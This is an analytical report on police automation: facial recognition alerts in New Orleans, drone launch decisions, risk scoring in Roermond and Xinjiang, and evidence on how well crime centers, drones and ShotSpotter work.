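In New Orleans, an alert could reach an officer's phone without passing through the checks the city had set up. In 2022 the city council limited police use of facial recognition to certain violent crimes and required oversight by trained examiners at a state facility. But as The Marshall Project (2025) points out, the council had assumed that police would do the searching. Project NOLA, a nonprofit founded by former police detective Bryan Lagarde, sent the alerts from its network of cameras on private property.

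Bolts reported that Project NOLA, a private organization, buys and places the cameras, keeps the database of suspects and monitors footage from an office on the University of New Orleans campus. More than 200 of its cameras could recognize faces. When the software found a possible match, an app notified officers in real time, according to Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI facial recognition camera network* (2025). The first public employee to judge a match could therefore be an officer already on the street.

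The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025) made the arrangement public that May. The newspaper knew of no precedent in any major American city. According to Biometric Update, at least 34 arrests followed the alerts, but police did not report them to the council or include them in the quarterly filings that the ordinance required. Without those reports, the council had no good way to find out how many alerts had identified the wrong person.

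Police Superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick had already paused the alerts in April 2025, after concluding that they might violate the ordinance. She told NPR in a story on Michigan Public (2025) that they would not resume until the department was clearly within the law. In July, however, she asked the council to allow them, citing the January 1 attack on Bourbon Street and the escape of ten inmates from the city jail on May 16. Biometric Update reported that Project NOLA had used facial recognition to track one of the escapees. That was a month after the pause, so the nonprofit's software was still matching faces even though the police had officially stopped receiving live alerts.

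By September, the council had delayed its decision on an ordinance that would have formally authorized live facial recognition, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025). Police lost remote access to Project NOLA's network that fall. They regained it by December, with more than 5,000 cameras, but the facial recognition alerts remained suspended, according to Biometric Update's *Project NOLA reopens network to New Orleans Police, LFR alerts still suspended*.

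Whether the alerts stopped is in dispute. *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026) says that the program was still operating in April 2026 and that police were using it in more troubling ways than the first reports had described. The allegation comes from the ACLU, which opposes this use of the technology. Still, when a private group runs the cameras, the watchlist and the software, a police chief's announcement alone cannot establish that officers no longer get the results.

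### Drones that a person launches

Launching a drone, steering it and recalling it are separate decisions, and a department can automate one without the others. EFF found that by February 2026, more than 1,000 public safety agencies had the federal waivers required to run drone-as-first-responder programs. A waiver permits the flights but doesn't determine who decides to launch them.

In Brookhaven, Georgia, people decide whether to send a drone to a 911 call. According to a guide to drone programs from the Criminal Justice Technology Testing and Evaluation Center, a communications operator there listens to 911 calls live and goes through a mental checklist: the type of call, the drone's line of sight, the safety of the responding officers and whether the drone could provide useful information before they arrive. If a flight seems worthwhile, the operator requests one from a pilot stationed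 on a rooftop, who launches the drone after getting authorization. The pilot controls the flight and would presumably call the drone back too. Since the operator and the pilot are different people, either could notice that a flight is unnecessary.

Brookhaven's software more indirectly influenced where the drones are stationed. The department mapped residents' calls and officer-initiated activity, then used the maps to choose its two launch sites. Captain Abrem Ayana said the two were concentrated in the same areas. Including the residents' calls makes a feedback loop somewhat less likely.

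The Calgary Police Service, in Canada, also has a person launch the drone. In its 2026 trial, a sworn member with pilot training deploys it remotely when an eligible call comes in, according to the City of Calgary.

Fairfax County, Virginia, has automated part of the work that Brookhaven's operator does. In July 2026 the county's police department announced that AI was transcribing 911 calls as people spoke. The system, which includes Axon's Prepared software, uses the county's dispatch protocols to identify calls that qualify for a drone. It then notifies staff in the real-time crime center, who can launch one while the dispatcher is still questioning the caller.

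Dispatchers in Fairfax still evaluate the information and decide whom to send. It is less clear whether a person approves each drone launch. The department described the alert as "enabling" a drone deployment, which suggests that crime center staff approve it, but a photo caption described a docked drone as "ready to automatically deploy". The department did not say who steers the drone or who can recall it. Even if staff approve every flight and can reject false alarms, they may never see a call that the software misses.

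Omaha, Nebraska, connects its drones to gunshot sensors. SoundThinking's *ShotSpotter and Drones as First Responder* explains that a ShotSpotter alert appears on the police department's drone dashboard, and a pilot can launch a drone toward the location in about 20 seconds. The drone then climbs to 200 feet and flies there by itself. Skydio's *Omaha Police Department gets drones on scene in 90 seconds* gives a less complete account, saying that alerts "trigger" the program, which could suggest that no one has to approve a flight.

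Omaha therefore has a human in the loop at launch, though 20 seconds leaves little time to question an alert. The pilot supervises the drone during the flight, but federal authorization allows one pilot to operate up to four, and a pilot occupied with one scene could be slow to recall a drone from another. The department logs flight paths and camera activity, which would help it investigate a complaint.

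A person can also approve a flight without deciding everything the drone will record. Some Flock drones can read license plates, so a drone on its way to a burglary could log cars that have nothing to do with the call. EFF reported that not every Flock drone was running this feature, but some departments, including Redondo Beach, California's, planned to activate it. If the plate reader is on by default, the software collects those records without anyone choosing which cars to log.

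### Drones that software launches

Miami Beach, Florida, has the clearest example of an automatic launch in the field, although it is a pilot and most of the city's drone flights are still manual. An officer who wants backup during a traffic stop can request it through a body camera, which broadcasts the officer's GPS position. Skydio's software detects the signal, and a drone takes off and flies to the officer without anyone steering it. The Criminal Justice Technology Testing and Evaluation Center notes that this reduces the burden on the department's analysts.

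A person requests the help, and the software turns the request into a flight, apparently without a second person's approval. This is relatively modest automation because the officer knows why the drone is coming and the location doesn't depend on a guess. The driver at the traffic stop has no say, and a drone overhead may make the stop feel more serious. The center does not identify who can recall these flights, but it explains that flight software generally allows a user to take over from another pilot and that drones can return on a manual or automatic command.

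Launching a drone automatically on a gunshot alert removes more human judgment. SoundThinking (2025) advertises a system that combines its gunshot sensors with drones. When an alert arrives, "the drone automatically launches and flies to the exact location". The company promises automated response around the clock and more coverage without more staff. In the advertisement, it does not say who, if anyone, approves the launch, or who can stop or recall the flight. The company's reviewer normally confirms the gunfire first, but does not decide whether a police drone should film the street.

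Police practice can fall well short of the automation advertised. Police in Pueblo, Colorado, expect to adopt automatic drone launches, but according to SoundThinking's account of the program, they do not launch drones without approval, because of wind and other weather, other missions in the area and the limits of drone coverage. These are good reasons for a person to check the flight, but none of them concerns whether the alert is correct or whether the people below should be under surveillance. Software could eventually make these checks. If the department had no other reasons for requiring approval, it might then drop the requirement without considering whether the alert is correct or the surveillance is justified.

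The most ambitious project is in Montevideo, Uruguay. In June 2026 the software company FlytBase announced a citywide program with the country's Interior Ministry and a local firm, Timerix. Under the plan, an alert from ShotSpotter, which Montevideo has used since 2023, can send a drone from a nearby dock to stream video to a command center. FlytBase's software coordinates flights from the different docks, so it would handle the launch and much of the steering.

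People in the command center would watch the video, but neither FlytBase nor Timerix has said publicly who could cancel a launch or recall a drone. Their statements, as DroneDJ reported them, also don't include the number of automatic flights. The ministry hopes other Latin American agencies will copy the program, in which case the arrangements for approving and recalling flights would matter well beyond Montevideo.

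Even the federal guide is inconsistent about automatic drone launches, describing "minimal human intervention" in one place and no human involvement in another. A city council asked to approve these launches would need to find out which events can trigger one, whether someone can cancel the flight before takeoff, and whether that person has other duties at the time.

### What "agentic" policing means in 2026

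In AI research, an agent is software that pursues a goal over several steps, using the result of each step to choose the next. Police vendors use the word more loosely. Lindsey, in *How agentic AI enhances crime prevention, streamlines evidence collection*, defines agentic AI as AI that "autonomously detects, validates and responds to security threats". A camera that only follows a fixed rule to turn toward a gunshot could almost meet that definition.

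Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, worries about more capable systems. In Stateline's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind*, he predicts that police will put all their data into an AI model and ask it for the most likely suspect. Officers and prosecutors would then have to work backward from the answer to check whether it was right. He considers this the reverse of how investigations have always worked.

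AI companies reply that officers review and approve what the software produces. Zach Barden, a product manager at the police software company Mark43, said that AI should increase accountability. Review only partly answers Ferguson's objection, because an officer who checks the case against a suspect may never look for the suspects the software left out.

The AI tools police have adopted so far mostly help with paperwork and answer questions. Mark43 told Stateline that dozens of agencies were using, testing or evaluating its AI features, which draft reports and summarize cases. Axon Assistant lets officers ask for information in ordinary language, and Axon says the final action is the officer's. Arkansas is developing a platform to connect police data across the state and support more advanced analysis.

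Emirates 24|7's *Dubai Police maps out AI‑driven digital transformation plan* (2026) reported a target of turning half of "government processes" into "self‑executing operations" with agentic AI. This target applies to government administration in general and does not establish that software will choose whom Dubai's police watch.

Axon has advertised something closer to an automated chain of surveillance decisions. In a scenario in Police Magazine, someone calls 911 about a car accident. Software transcribes the call and finds the location, a nearby traffic camera activates automatically, and a drone takes off. Fairfax County uses the same transcription product, but its software alerts crime center staff before a drone launches. Axon's scenario is hypothetical, so it is weak evidence of what any department does.

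Police therefore already use several parts of agentic policing, including automatic detection, matching and, in a few places, drone flight. None of the departments described here has reported using a single system that identifies a suspect, chooses sensors to follow that person and revises its plan as new information arrives. The technology for such a system is probably not far off, since departments already have many of the components on one platform.

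The table compares these deployments with the steps in the decision chain. People decide on stops and arrests in all of them.

| Deployment | Status | Who or what detects the event? | Who or what makes the link or sets the priority? | Who or what directs the camera or drone? | Who decides whether officers respond? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusus search | In service | Callers or sensors | Software finds matches and staff choose among them | Staff | Police staff |
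| Citigraf | In service, according to Genetec | Callers or sensors | Software lists possible leads | Software suggests video feeds | Police staff |
| Plate hotlist alerts | In service | Software | Software, using a list people compiled | Cameras are usually fixed | Police who receive the alert |
| Axon Vision | Announced April 2026 | Software | Software, then human reviewers | Operators | Police staff |
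| New Orleans face alerts | Officially paused April 2025; ACLU disputes this | Software | Software, using Project NOLA's list | Project NOLA places the cameras | Officers who receive the alert |
| Brookhaven drones | In service | Callers | Communications operator | Operator requests, pilot launches | Police staff |
| Calgary drones | Trial | Callers | Police staff | Sworn pilot | Police staff |
| Fairfax County drones | In service | Callers | Software flags the call | Apparently crime center staff | Dispatchers |
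| Omaha drones | In service | Gunshot sensors and a company reviewer | No suspect identified | Pilot launches, drone flies itself | Police staff |
| Pueblo drones | In service; automatic launch planned | Gunshot sensors and a company reviewer | No suspect identified | A person approves the launch | Police staff |
| Miami Beach backup drones | Pilot project | Officer | Officer | Software, at the officer's request | Police staff |
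| SoundThinking's drone package | Advertised | Gunshot sensors and a company reviewer | No suspect identified | Software | Police staff |
| Montevideo drones | Announced June 2026 | Gunshot sensors | No suspect identified | Software | Police staff |

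## What happened when police systems scored whole populations?

Most of the deployments described so far start with an incident or a list of wanted cars, but two police projects screened everyone to look for suspects. In Roermond, a small Dutch city, police gave passing cars a risk score to look for pickpockets and shoplifters. In Xinjiang, a region of northwest China, the authorities collected data on the whole population and used it to choose people to investigate. They then sent many of those people to internment camps.

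The harm was far greater in Xinjiang, where residents risked months or years in a camp without a trial, than in Roermond, where drivers risked an unjustified stop in a democracy with independent courts. The cases are comparable because in both, software chose the suspects and a person formally decided what to do about them.

### The Sensing project in Roermond

In July 2018 Dutch police announced a trial with a university partner in Roermond, which has about 42,000 residents and an outlet shopping center near the German border that draws 8 million visitors a year. Eindhoven University of Technology's *Data correlation helps recognize pickpockets* describes a plan to combine license plates, camera images, social media messages and marketing data so that police could stop gangs before they stole anything. The working system was narrower, relying on plate readers and on cameras that recognized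 a car's make, model and color, although police also experimented with radar scanners that could count the people inside.

The most detailed account is Amnesty International's *We Sense Trouble* (2020). Between September 2019 and August 2020, Amnesty's researchers studied press reports, academic work and documents released under freedom of information law. They then interviewed two senior police officers and let the police correct their description of the project. They did not examine individual stops, because the police records were too limited to show who had been affected. The report is therefore good evidence of how police designed the system but weak evidence of how officers treated drivers.

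Police wanted to catch "mobile bandits", their term for traveling foreign groups that commit property crimes. They turned a profile of these groups into simple rules. Amnesty International concluded that a car probably earned points if it:

- carried several people
- took a certain route, such as from Germany toward the shopping center
- had a Romanian or German license plate
- was a small white German rental car, three to five years old
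- was stolen, had false plates or had a link to earlier crime.

The software added up the points, and a total above the threshold produced a hit. Police never disclosed the threshold or the points for each rule, so outsiders cannot work out which combinations produced a hit. Only the last rule has much to do with crime. Police doubted the rule about passengers, because most visitors to the shopping center arrive with company. Several rules also overlap, which allowed double counting. A German rental car coming from Germany could have earned points for its plate, its type and its route.

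The system automatically sent each hit to patrol officers, showing them where the car was and whether police had already registered it in connection with mobile banditry or it had only matched several rules. Officers could ignore the hit or accept it. If they accepted it, an intelligence center in Maastricht entered it in the police's operational databases. That entry linked the car to mobile banditry even if the officers then found nothing wrong. When the officers caught up with the car, they looked at the people inside and decided whether to stop it.

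Dutch traffic law let police stop any driver as long as they also checked compliance with traffic rules, for example by asking for a driver's license. They often then asked drivers to open the trunk, and many drivers did not know they could refuse. Amnesty International considered this a misuse of traffic powers to look for thieves.

### Suspects, hits and stops

The system was built around a definition of mobile banditry that left out most of Roermond's suspected thieves. Between 2010 and 2014, police recorded 1,854 people suspected of shoplifting or pickpocketing in the city. About 60% of them (1,106) were Dutch, and around 22% had an Eastern European nationality. Only 313, or 17%, met the definition, which excluded Dutch citizens, people born in the Netherlands and registered residents.

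The justice minister replied that mobile gangs committed a third of the offenses in Roermond. Dagmar Oudshoorn (2021), the director of Amnesty's Dutch branch, quotes this reply at length in *Reactie Amnesty International op kabinetsreactie rapport ‘We Sense Trouble’* and objects that the police figures do not support it. The minister counted offenses and the police counted suspects, so they could both be right if gang members steal more often than other thieves. But with a few hundred suspects a year among millions of visitors, nearly all the cars that fit the profile were probably carrying shoppers.

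The rule about license plates caused the most controversy. In 2018 police said that a Romanian plate would add points. By August 2020 they had found the rule too generic, and Amnesty International reports in one place that they had turned it off and in another that they were considering doing so. That December, the minister still listed the plate's country as part of the profile, but said that it could not produce a hit by itself. This is a weak defense, because in a points system the plate can still determine whether a car is a hit. If the threshold is 10 and a car has 8 points from other rules, 3 points for a Romanian plate produce a hit. The minister had also told parliament in October that algorithms may not use nationality or ethnicity as a risk factor, and that police should not use plates to get around this ban.

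Police could not say whether the system worked. They followed up only some of the hits, because officers were often unavailable or chose not to respond, and they left most scores unanalyzed. They also seem not to have examined cars below the threshold, so they could not learn which thieves the profile missed. When they evaluated a stop, they counted it as a success if the car then left Roermond, so a driver who never meant to stop in the city would have counted as a deterred thief. They could count a success even when a patrol car had only driven past.

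Parliament did receive one set of figures. In answers cited by Oudshoorn, the minister said that the system led to 20 checks in the last quarter of 2019 and that the profile had selected 10 of those cars correctly. The project called a hit "positive" when the people in the car matched the target profile, whether or not they had committed a crime, so the apparent precision of 50% doesn't measure how often the system found offenders. Nobody published how many of the 20 checks led to a prosecution.

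Better records would have helped. Amnesty International recommends stop forms, which record the reason for a stop and its result. The officer gives a copy to the person stopped. In a Spanish pilot, officers who used such forms cut their stops from 958 to 396 a month, while the share that uncovered a crime rose from 6% to 17%, or from about 57 crimes a month to about 67. The steering group for the Roermond project later said it would consider using the forms.

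The minister argued that the project already had a way to correct its mistakes. After an unjustified stop, he or she said, police put the plate on a "whitelist" so that they would not keep stopping the same driver. But Amnesty's staff learned from the steering group that police had no criteria for calling a stop unjustified. Each officer decided what to enter in the database, even if the stop had uncovered no offense. One innocent driver could be put on the whitelist while another got a police record that raised the car's next score.

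### The official reply and the end of the project

The police and the minister both denied that this was predictive policing. Police said they relied on actual behavior and available information. The minister defined predictive policing as forecasting behavior from historical information, and described the Roermond project as "risk assessment based on profiles". Amnesty's definition covers any program that uses data and a model to estimate the risk of a crime. Under either definition, police were stopping people for thefts they had not yet committed, based on signs such as their route.

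The minister also rejected the charge of mass surveillance, because the cameras covered only certain roads to the shopping center and worked like plate readers on highways. Oudshoorn replied that highway readers look for wanted plates, while the Sensing project scored every car. Police kept the hits for a year. They kept the data on all the other cars for a month to learn from their movements.

Other safeguards were mostly formal or hidden from the public. The minister said a public prosecutor had approved the profile and police had assessed the privacy risks, but Amnesty had asked for the assessment and not received it. The mayor, the prosecutor and the police ran the project through the steering group, which agreed in 2017 not to tell the city council about it until there were results. In April 2018 the group decided that communication should stay "low-profile".

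The project ended in October 2020, shortly after Amnesty published its report, but Neslen (2021) reported in *Pushback against AI policing in Europe heats up over racism fears* that police said they did not have enough staff to follow up the data. A police spokeswoman also defended the system, saying that the data "always" had a human check and that an Eastern European plate was never enough to attract special attention.

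### Xinjiang's Integrated Joint Operations Platform

In Xinjiang, the government used software to help carry out a campaign of mass detention that began in late 2016 and targeted the region's 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. By 2019, up to one million people were in camps, according to credible estimates cited in Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression*. The government presented the campaign as a response to terrorism. Riots in the regional capital in 2009 had killed nearly 200 people, most of them Han Chinese, and attacks by Uyghurs from 2013 onward killed dozens more.

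The Integrated Joint Operations Platform is one of the main surveillance systems in the region. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the mobile app that officials used to communicate with the platform, and hired the German security company Cure53 to reverse engineer it. The researchers read the source code of a November 2017 version and reconstructed many of its screens. They had no password and did not connect to the platform's servers, so they could see the app's instructions to officials but not how the central system analyzed its data.

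The platform drew on street cameras, some with facial recognition, and on devices that record the identifiers of nearby phones and computers. It also used data from checkpoints and gas stations, and apparently from electricity records and package deliveries. Officials who visited people at home added details such as the residents' height, blood type and religious practices. The system linked all of this to each person's national identity number.

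Much of the platform seems to have run on simple rules instead of advanced AI. If the person buying gas was not the car's registered owner, for example, the system flagged the purchase for an officer to investigate. It also flagged people who used an unusual amount of electricity, whose phones dropped off the network or who stayed abroad "for too long". Having a relative with a new phone number could be enough. The app also listed 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp. Most of this behavior was legal in China.

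The platform sent these cases to officials as "investigative missions". In an electricity case, the official received the meter readings and questioned the resident, who had to account for them. The official then picked an explanation from a menu, which included innocent reasons such as new appliances, renovation or farming, but also an option to mark the person as suspicious because there was "no explanation". Finally, the official reported whether police should investigate further. At checkpoints, the app could give a more direct order. Its code listed three actions: collect information, hold the person for interrogation, or arrest them immediately.

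A former resident whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim described setting off an alarm when he entered a shopping mall, a week after his release from several weeks in police detention. Police told him to stay away from public places. When he protested that he had been able to go out all week, an officer explained that "they update the list every day."

### One week in June 2017

The best evidence of what happened after the platform flagged someone comes from secret government bulletins leaked to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ). One bulletin, dated June 25, 2017, reports that the platform flagged 24,412 "suspicious" people in southern Xinjiang. ICIJ says this took place over seven days, while The Irish Times' *China Cables*, based on the same leak, says six. After officials checked the names, the results were as follows:

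| What happened | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Officials sent them to "education and training", meaning the camps | 15,683 | 64% |
| Officials were "temporarily unable" to detain them | 5,508 | 23% |
| Officials put them under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Police detained them on criminal grounds | 706 | 3% |
| The reported figures do not account for them | 419 | 2% |

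Some of the people in the second row could not be found, and others had died while someone else went on using their identity cards. If officials still meant to detain the rest, they wanted to lock up about nine in ten of the people the platform had flagged. Officials did go through the names, but at most 419 people, fewer than 2%, could have come through the check with no consequences.

In another bulletin, the government counted almost 1.87 million Uyghur users of Zapya, a file-sharing app, and said that 32 of them had joined terrorist organizations. That is about one in 58,000, so by the government's own count, using the app was practically useless as a signal that someone was a terrorist.

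China's government dismissed the leak as "pure fabrication and fake news". Its embassy in London said Xinjiang had no detention camps, only vocational training centers for preventing terrorism, and that the trainees' personal freedom was "fully guaranteed". The embassy also said the region had had no terrorist incident for three years. Experts who examined the bulletins for ICIJ judged them authentic, and the former detainees' accounts contradict the claim about personal freedom. Even if there had been no attacks, that would not show that the people in the camps had been dangerous.

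Human Rights Watch (2020) analyzed a leaked spreadsheet titled "List of IJOP Trainees", which lists more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu, a prefecture in Xinjiang. According to the version republished by IFEX, a network of free expression groups, the vast majority of the people flagged by the IJOP platform seem to have been detained for lawful, nonviolent behavior. Around the recorded time of one woman's detention, police questioned her about her sister, who lived abroad. China's constitution requires a prosecutor or a court to approve an arrest, but Human Rights Watch found no sign that either was involved.

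*The Karakax List* examines another leaked document, in which officials recorded the evidence on 311 interned people and a verdict on whether to release each one. All had relatives who had gone abroad and not come back. Many appear in more than one row, mainly because the verdicts differ. This suggests that officials made individual judgments, but only after the person was in a camp. The Aksu spreadsheet dates from late 2018, so it cannot show how the platform works today.

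### What the officer could know, question or refuse

| | Roermond | Xinjiang |
|---|---|---|
| What did the alert tell the officer? | Where the car was, and whether it was already on record or only fit the profile | Who the person was and what "problem" the system had found |
| What could the officer question? | Whether these particular passengers were worth stopping | Whether the person had a good enough explanation |
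| Could the officer refuse? | Yes, without giving a reason | Officially the choice was often open, but leniency could be dangerous |
| Could the officer know how often such alerts were right? | No, because police did not measure it | Nothing in the app appears to have shown it |
| What could the flagged person do? | Go to court, probably without knowing that a score had led to the stop | Very little, with no formal way to see the data or seek redress |

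Dutch officers were free in practice to ignore a hit, which probably spared some drivers a stop. A shortage of staff may have spared more. But officers had little chance of correcting the profile's mistakes, because they couldn't tell by looking into a car whether the passengers planned to steal or to shop. They could only compare the passengers with their own idea of a mobile bandit. Ethnic stereotypes could do the most damage at this step, and without stop records nobody could tell whether they did. Officers also had no say in the collection of everyone's movements, which took place whether or not anyone responded to a hit.

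In Xinjiang, officials were under pressure to detain people. The app scored them on how well they completed their tasks, and the campaign also detained officials whom the government thought disloyal, with those from ethnic minorities in particular danger. The leaked instructions required officials to act unless they could rule out suspicion, which is nearly impossible when someone is suspected for having a relative abroad. The software found names quickly, but the government had decided that lawful behavior was a reason to intern people, and a more accurate program would have served the same policy. James Mulvenon, an expert who authenticated the bulletins for ICIJ, described the platform as replacing human judgment with AI, which puts too much of the blame on the software.

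### Amnesty's call for a ban

If a human decision offers so little protection, one answer is to ban the scoring itself. In 2020 Amnesty International asked the Netherlands to halt the Sensing project and similar experiments, and to ban police algorithms that lacked proper safeguards. Amnesty's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) goes further and argues for a complete ban on risk profiling in policing, welfare and migration, which would also exceed EU law's existing limits on profiling.

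Amnesty International argues that biased police records produce biased scores, according to Computer Weekly's *Amnesty calls for ban on AI risk-profiling systems*. It also argues that no data could ever be good enough to predict whether an individual will commit a crime, because human behavior changes and is not fully determined. "There is no technical way to fix societal issues," said Alexander Laufer, a researcher at Amnesty (2026).

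The claim about prediction is too strong. A score can be useful without being certain, and officers who work without one also make predictions, often from the same biased history. Brian MacDonald, who ran the company formerly called PredPol, told Neslen that open, auditable data would always be better than an officer's intuition. The Roermond system does not support that defense, because its rules were secret and officers still made the final decision by intuition. The case for a ban is strongest for systems like this one, which score people for ordinary behavior and whose operators cannot show that the scores help police find criminals.

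Governments are moving in different directions. Sweden suspended a benefit-fraud detection system in November 2025 after investigations found that it wrongly flagged marginalized groups. Two months later, Britain announced £140 million for police AI. A ban would also need someone to enforce it. Dutch campaigners could obtain police documents, question senior officers and get a minister to answer in parliament. In Xinjiang, much of the surveillance already appeared to violate Chinese law, but no independent court could stop it.

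## How accurate and useful are these systems in practice?

Police in Roermond could not say whether their system worked. Researchers and auditors have learned more about American crime centers and gunshot sensors. The better studies suggest that crime centers help police solve somewhat more cases, while the evidence on whether they reduce crime is mixed. Gunshot alerts can bring officers to a scene faster, but most of the alerts that auditors examined led to no evidence of a shooting.

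### Crime centers and crime rates

Chicago opened its crime centers one police district at a time, from January 2017 to February 2019, so researchers could compare districts that had a center with districts that were still waiting for one. Each center had two officers, a supervisor and a civilian analyst.

RAND, a nonprofit research organization, estimated that crime fell by between 3% and 17%, depending on the category. It used a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change in crime in districts without a center from the change in districts with one. Route Fifty's *How tech helps Chicago keep a lid on crime* (2019) reported expected drops of 14.8% for robbery, 12.9% for burglary and 4.1% for battery.

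Kapustin, Neumann and Ludwig (2022), in *Policing and Management*, criticized this method. When districts start at different times, it partly compares districts that get a center later with those that already have one, so an effect that grows or fades can distort the estimate. The city had also put its first centers where gun violence was worst, just after a year in which homicides rose 60%, and violence might have fallen there anyway. Kapustin and colleagues therefore built comparison groups from smaller police areas whose earlier trends matched. They found that shootings and violent felonies fell by 32% in the first month and by 21% over the first three months, with no detectable change in arrests, stops or uses of force. The drop in gun violence seems to have shrunk after that. The researchers disclose a conflict of interest, as their lab at the University of Chicago had supplied analytical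 support to the centers.

Even the early drop doesn't show what the software contributed, because the centers also changed how commanders planned each day and gave them a crime analyst. Kapustin and colleagues treat the results mainly as evidence about management. The effect of one component, HunchLab, was easier to isolate. The program marks small high-crime areas for extra patrols, and it chose partly at random which areas to show officers on each shift. This changed where officers spent their time much more in some districts than in others. The researchers found no clear sign that the districts ignoring the program were the ones where extra patrols did the least good, although the estimates were noisy. Two districts can therefore get very different results from the same software because officers in one don't follow it.

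Baltimore copied Chicago's model in 2018, with nearly the opposite result. *The relationship between crime information centers and crime* (2025) used ten years of data to compare areas served by four centers with similar areas elsewhere in the city. Results varied by district, but recorded crime generally rose, especially crimes against people and crimes outdoors. The study attributes the rise to police getting better at detecting and documenting crime. This is plausible because street cameras can see outdoor crime, but police records alone can't confirm it. If a fall in recorded crime counts as prevention and a rise counts as detection, no result could count against the centers. Hospital records of gunshot and stab wounds would be a better test because they depend less on what police see.

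A center in Tallahassee, Florida, had its best results in recovering stolen vehicles. *Addressing Violence and Gun Crime in Tallahassee and Leon County, Florida* (Stults, Brancale and colleagues, 2026) compared monthly police records from before and after the center began operating in early 2023. The share of stolen vehicles that police recovered had been falling and began to improve. Vehicle thefts had been rising and began to fall, and arrests on outstanding warrants increased. Crimes against persons barely changed. This pattern fits the center's work, since its analysts spend much of their time reviewing plate alerts, which can do little about violence such as fights between relatives. But the analysis had no comparison area, so other changes around 2023 could also explain the results. A separate analysis of new plate readers found no immediate drop in thefts around them, and recoveries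 improved clearly only after about 15 months.

### Solving cases

Police "clear" a case when they arrest and charge someone, or "by exception" when they have enough evidence for an arrest but can't make one, for example because the suspect has died. *Do real-time crime centers improve case clearance?* (Arietti, 2023) compared clearance rates in Chicago's districts from 2013 to 2019. Having a center was associated with a relative increase of 5% in the clearance rate for violent crime and 12% for property crime. Districts cleared about 40% of violent crimes and 16.5% of property crimes on average, so both increases amount to roughly two more cases cleared per hundred.

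The result is somewhat fragile. Almost half of the violent crime clearances, excluding homicides, were exceptional, and when Arietti removed exceptional clearances, the effects on violent and property crime were no longer statistically significant. The effect on all crime combined, an 11% increase, remained significant. Arietti also followed RAND's general approach, so Kapustin and colleagues' criticism may apply here too. But a camera in one district can help solve a crime in the next, which would make the centers look less useful than they are. The centers' rooms and technology cost about $10.6 million, plus $600,000 a year, and Arietti did not assess whether the extra clearances were worth the cost.

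A study of Miami's center found a larger effect. As Arietti describes it, researchers compared 648 violent crimes that received the center's help with a sample of cases that did not. The odds of clearance were 66% higher with help, which would raise a 40% chance to about 53%, although police did not solve the cases any faster. But somebody chose which cases got help, and if analysts joined the ones that already had a good camera view or a partial plate, they would look effective even if they added little. The researchers adjusted for the neighborhood, the type of crime and features of each case, which reduces this problem but can't remove it.

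Video itself may explain much of the benefit. *Creating Solvability With Real-Time Crime Centers (RTCCs)* (Barao and Mastroianni, 2025) found that police in Hartford, Connecticut, were over four times more likely to clear a homicide or nonfatal shooting when they had video. Some of that difference probably reflects where the shootings happened, since a busy street has more witnesses as well as more cameras.

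Seattle's figures are harder to interpret. In its *New Analysis* (2026), the Seattle Police Department examined 220,000 responses to 911 calls and reported that officers were three times more likely to arrest an offender when they worked with the city's crime center. The department did not explain how it compared calls with and without the center's involvement. If analysts tend to join serious calls with a suspect to look for, arrests would be more common in those calls anyway, regardless of the sample size. The city's inspector general is managing an independent study by University of Pennsylvania evaluators.

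The department's main example also shows the risk of stopping the wrong person. In February 2026 an analyst was using a camera to check on someone who had reportedly overdosed, and noticed a man nearby whose clothes matched those of a suspect in a bar assault two weeks earlier. Officers confirmed the information and arrested him within an hour. To judge this method, the public would also need to know how often analysts send officers to someone who is only wearing similar clothes. Clearance rates don't measure this. A case can count as cleared without a conviction, and Arietti's data did not include the people police stopped by mistake.

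### Drone response times

In Brookhaven, Georgia, police drones responded to more than 1,700 calls in 2024 and arrived before officers at 72% of them, with an average response time of 70 seconds, according to the Criminal Justice Technology Testing and Evaluation Center's drone guide. Las Vegas reports a similar share of first arrivals. Both departments reported their own figures, without a comparison group.

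The speed is believable, because a drone takes off from a roof near the busiest areas and avoids traffic. It can also matter a great deal, since average police response times rose from 18 to 33 minutes in New York and from 51 to 146 minutes in New Orleans between 2019 and 2023, according to the guide. But Brookhaven's operators choose which calls get a drone, so the drone average describes calls that suit drones. A drone can also do less than an officer when it arrives. Some can carry a defibrillator or an overdose drug, but most of the time they can only watch.

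The benefit therefore depends on what people do with the video. A drone might show that a man reported to have a gun is holding a phone, which could prevent a shooting. It might also let a pilot cancel a call, which saves a patrol car a trip but could miss someone who needs help and has gone indoors. Arrival times don't show how often either happens. To find out, a department could compare similar calls received while a drone was available and while it was charging, counting injuries, uses of force and cancelled calls that officers later had to attend.

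### Gunshot alerts

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department’s Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) covers 50,176 ShotSpotter alerts that police responded to between January 2020 and May 2021. Officers recorded an outcome for 41,830 of them and found evidence of a gun crime in 4,556. That is 9.1% of all the alerts, which is the figure the office gives, and 10.9% of those with a recorded outcome.

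New York's results were similar. In 2024 the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight* found that police had confirmed between 8% and 20% of alerts as shootings in the months it sampled. The standard was fairly broad, since police could confirm a shooting with any one of a weapon, ballistic evidence, video, a witness, a victim, an arrest or a 911 call reporting a shooting. In June 2023 officers responded to 940 alerts. They confirmed 122 as shootings (13%), classified 47 as unfounded (5%), for example because the noise came from firecrackers, and could not confirm the other 771 (82%). Responding to the 818 alerts they did not confirm took about 427 hours.

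ShotSpotter still usually met its contract, which required it to detect 90% of outdoor gunfire. The police department calculated this as:

performance = alerts ÷ (alerts + shootings the sensors missed + shootings wrongly dismissed as other noise)

This formula counts every alert as a success, even if the noise was a firework, so more false alerts would raise the score. In Manhattan's worst month of 2022, there were 105 alerts, 25 missed shootings and 5 wrongly dismissed ones, for a score of 78%. If police confirmed 20% of those alerts, the highest rate in the audit, ShotSpotter would have caught 21 of 51 confirmed shootings, or 41%. The true detection rate may differ, because some unconfirmed alerts were probably real and some gunfire goes unnoticed by both the sensors and the police. But the gap between 78% and 41% shows how much the contract's score depends on assuming that every alert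 is correct.

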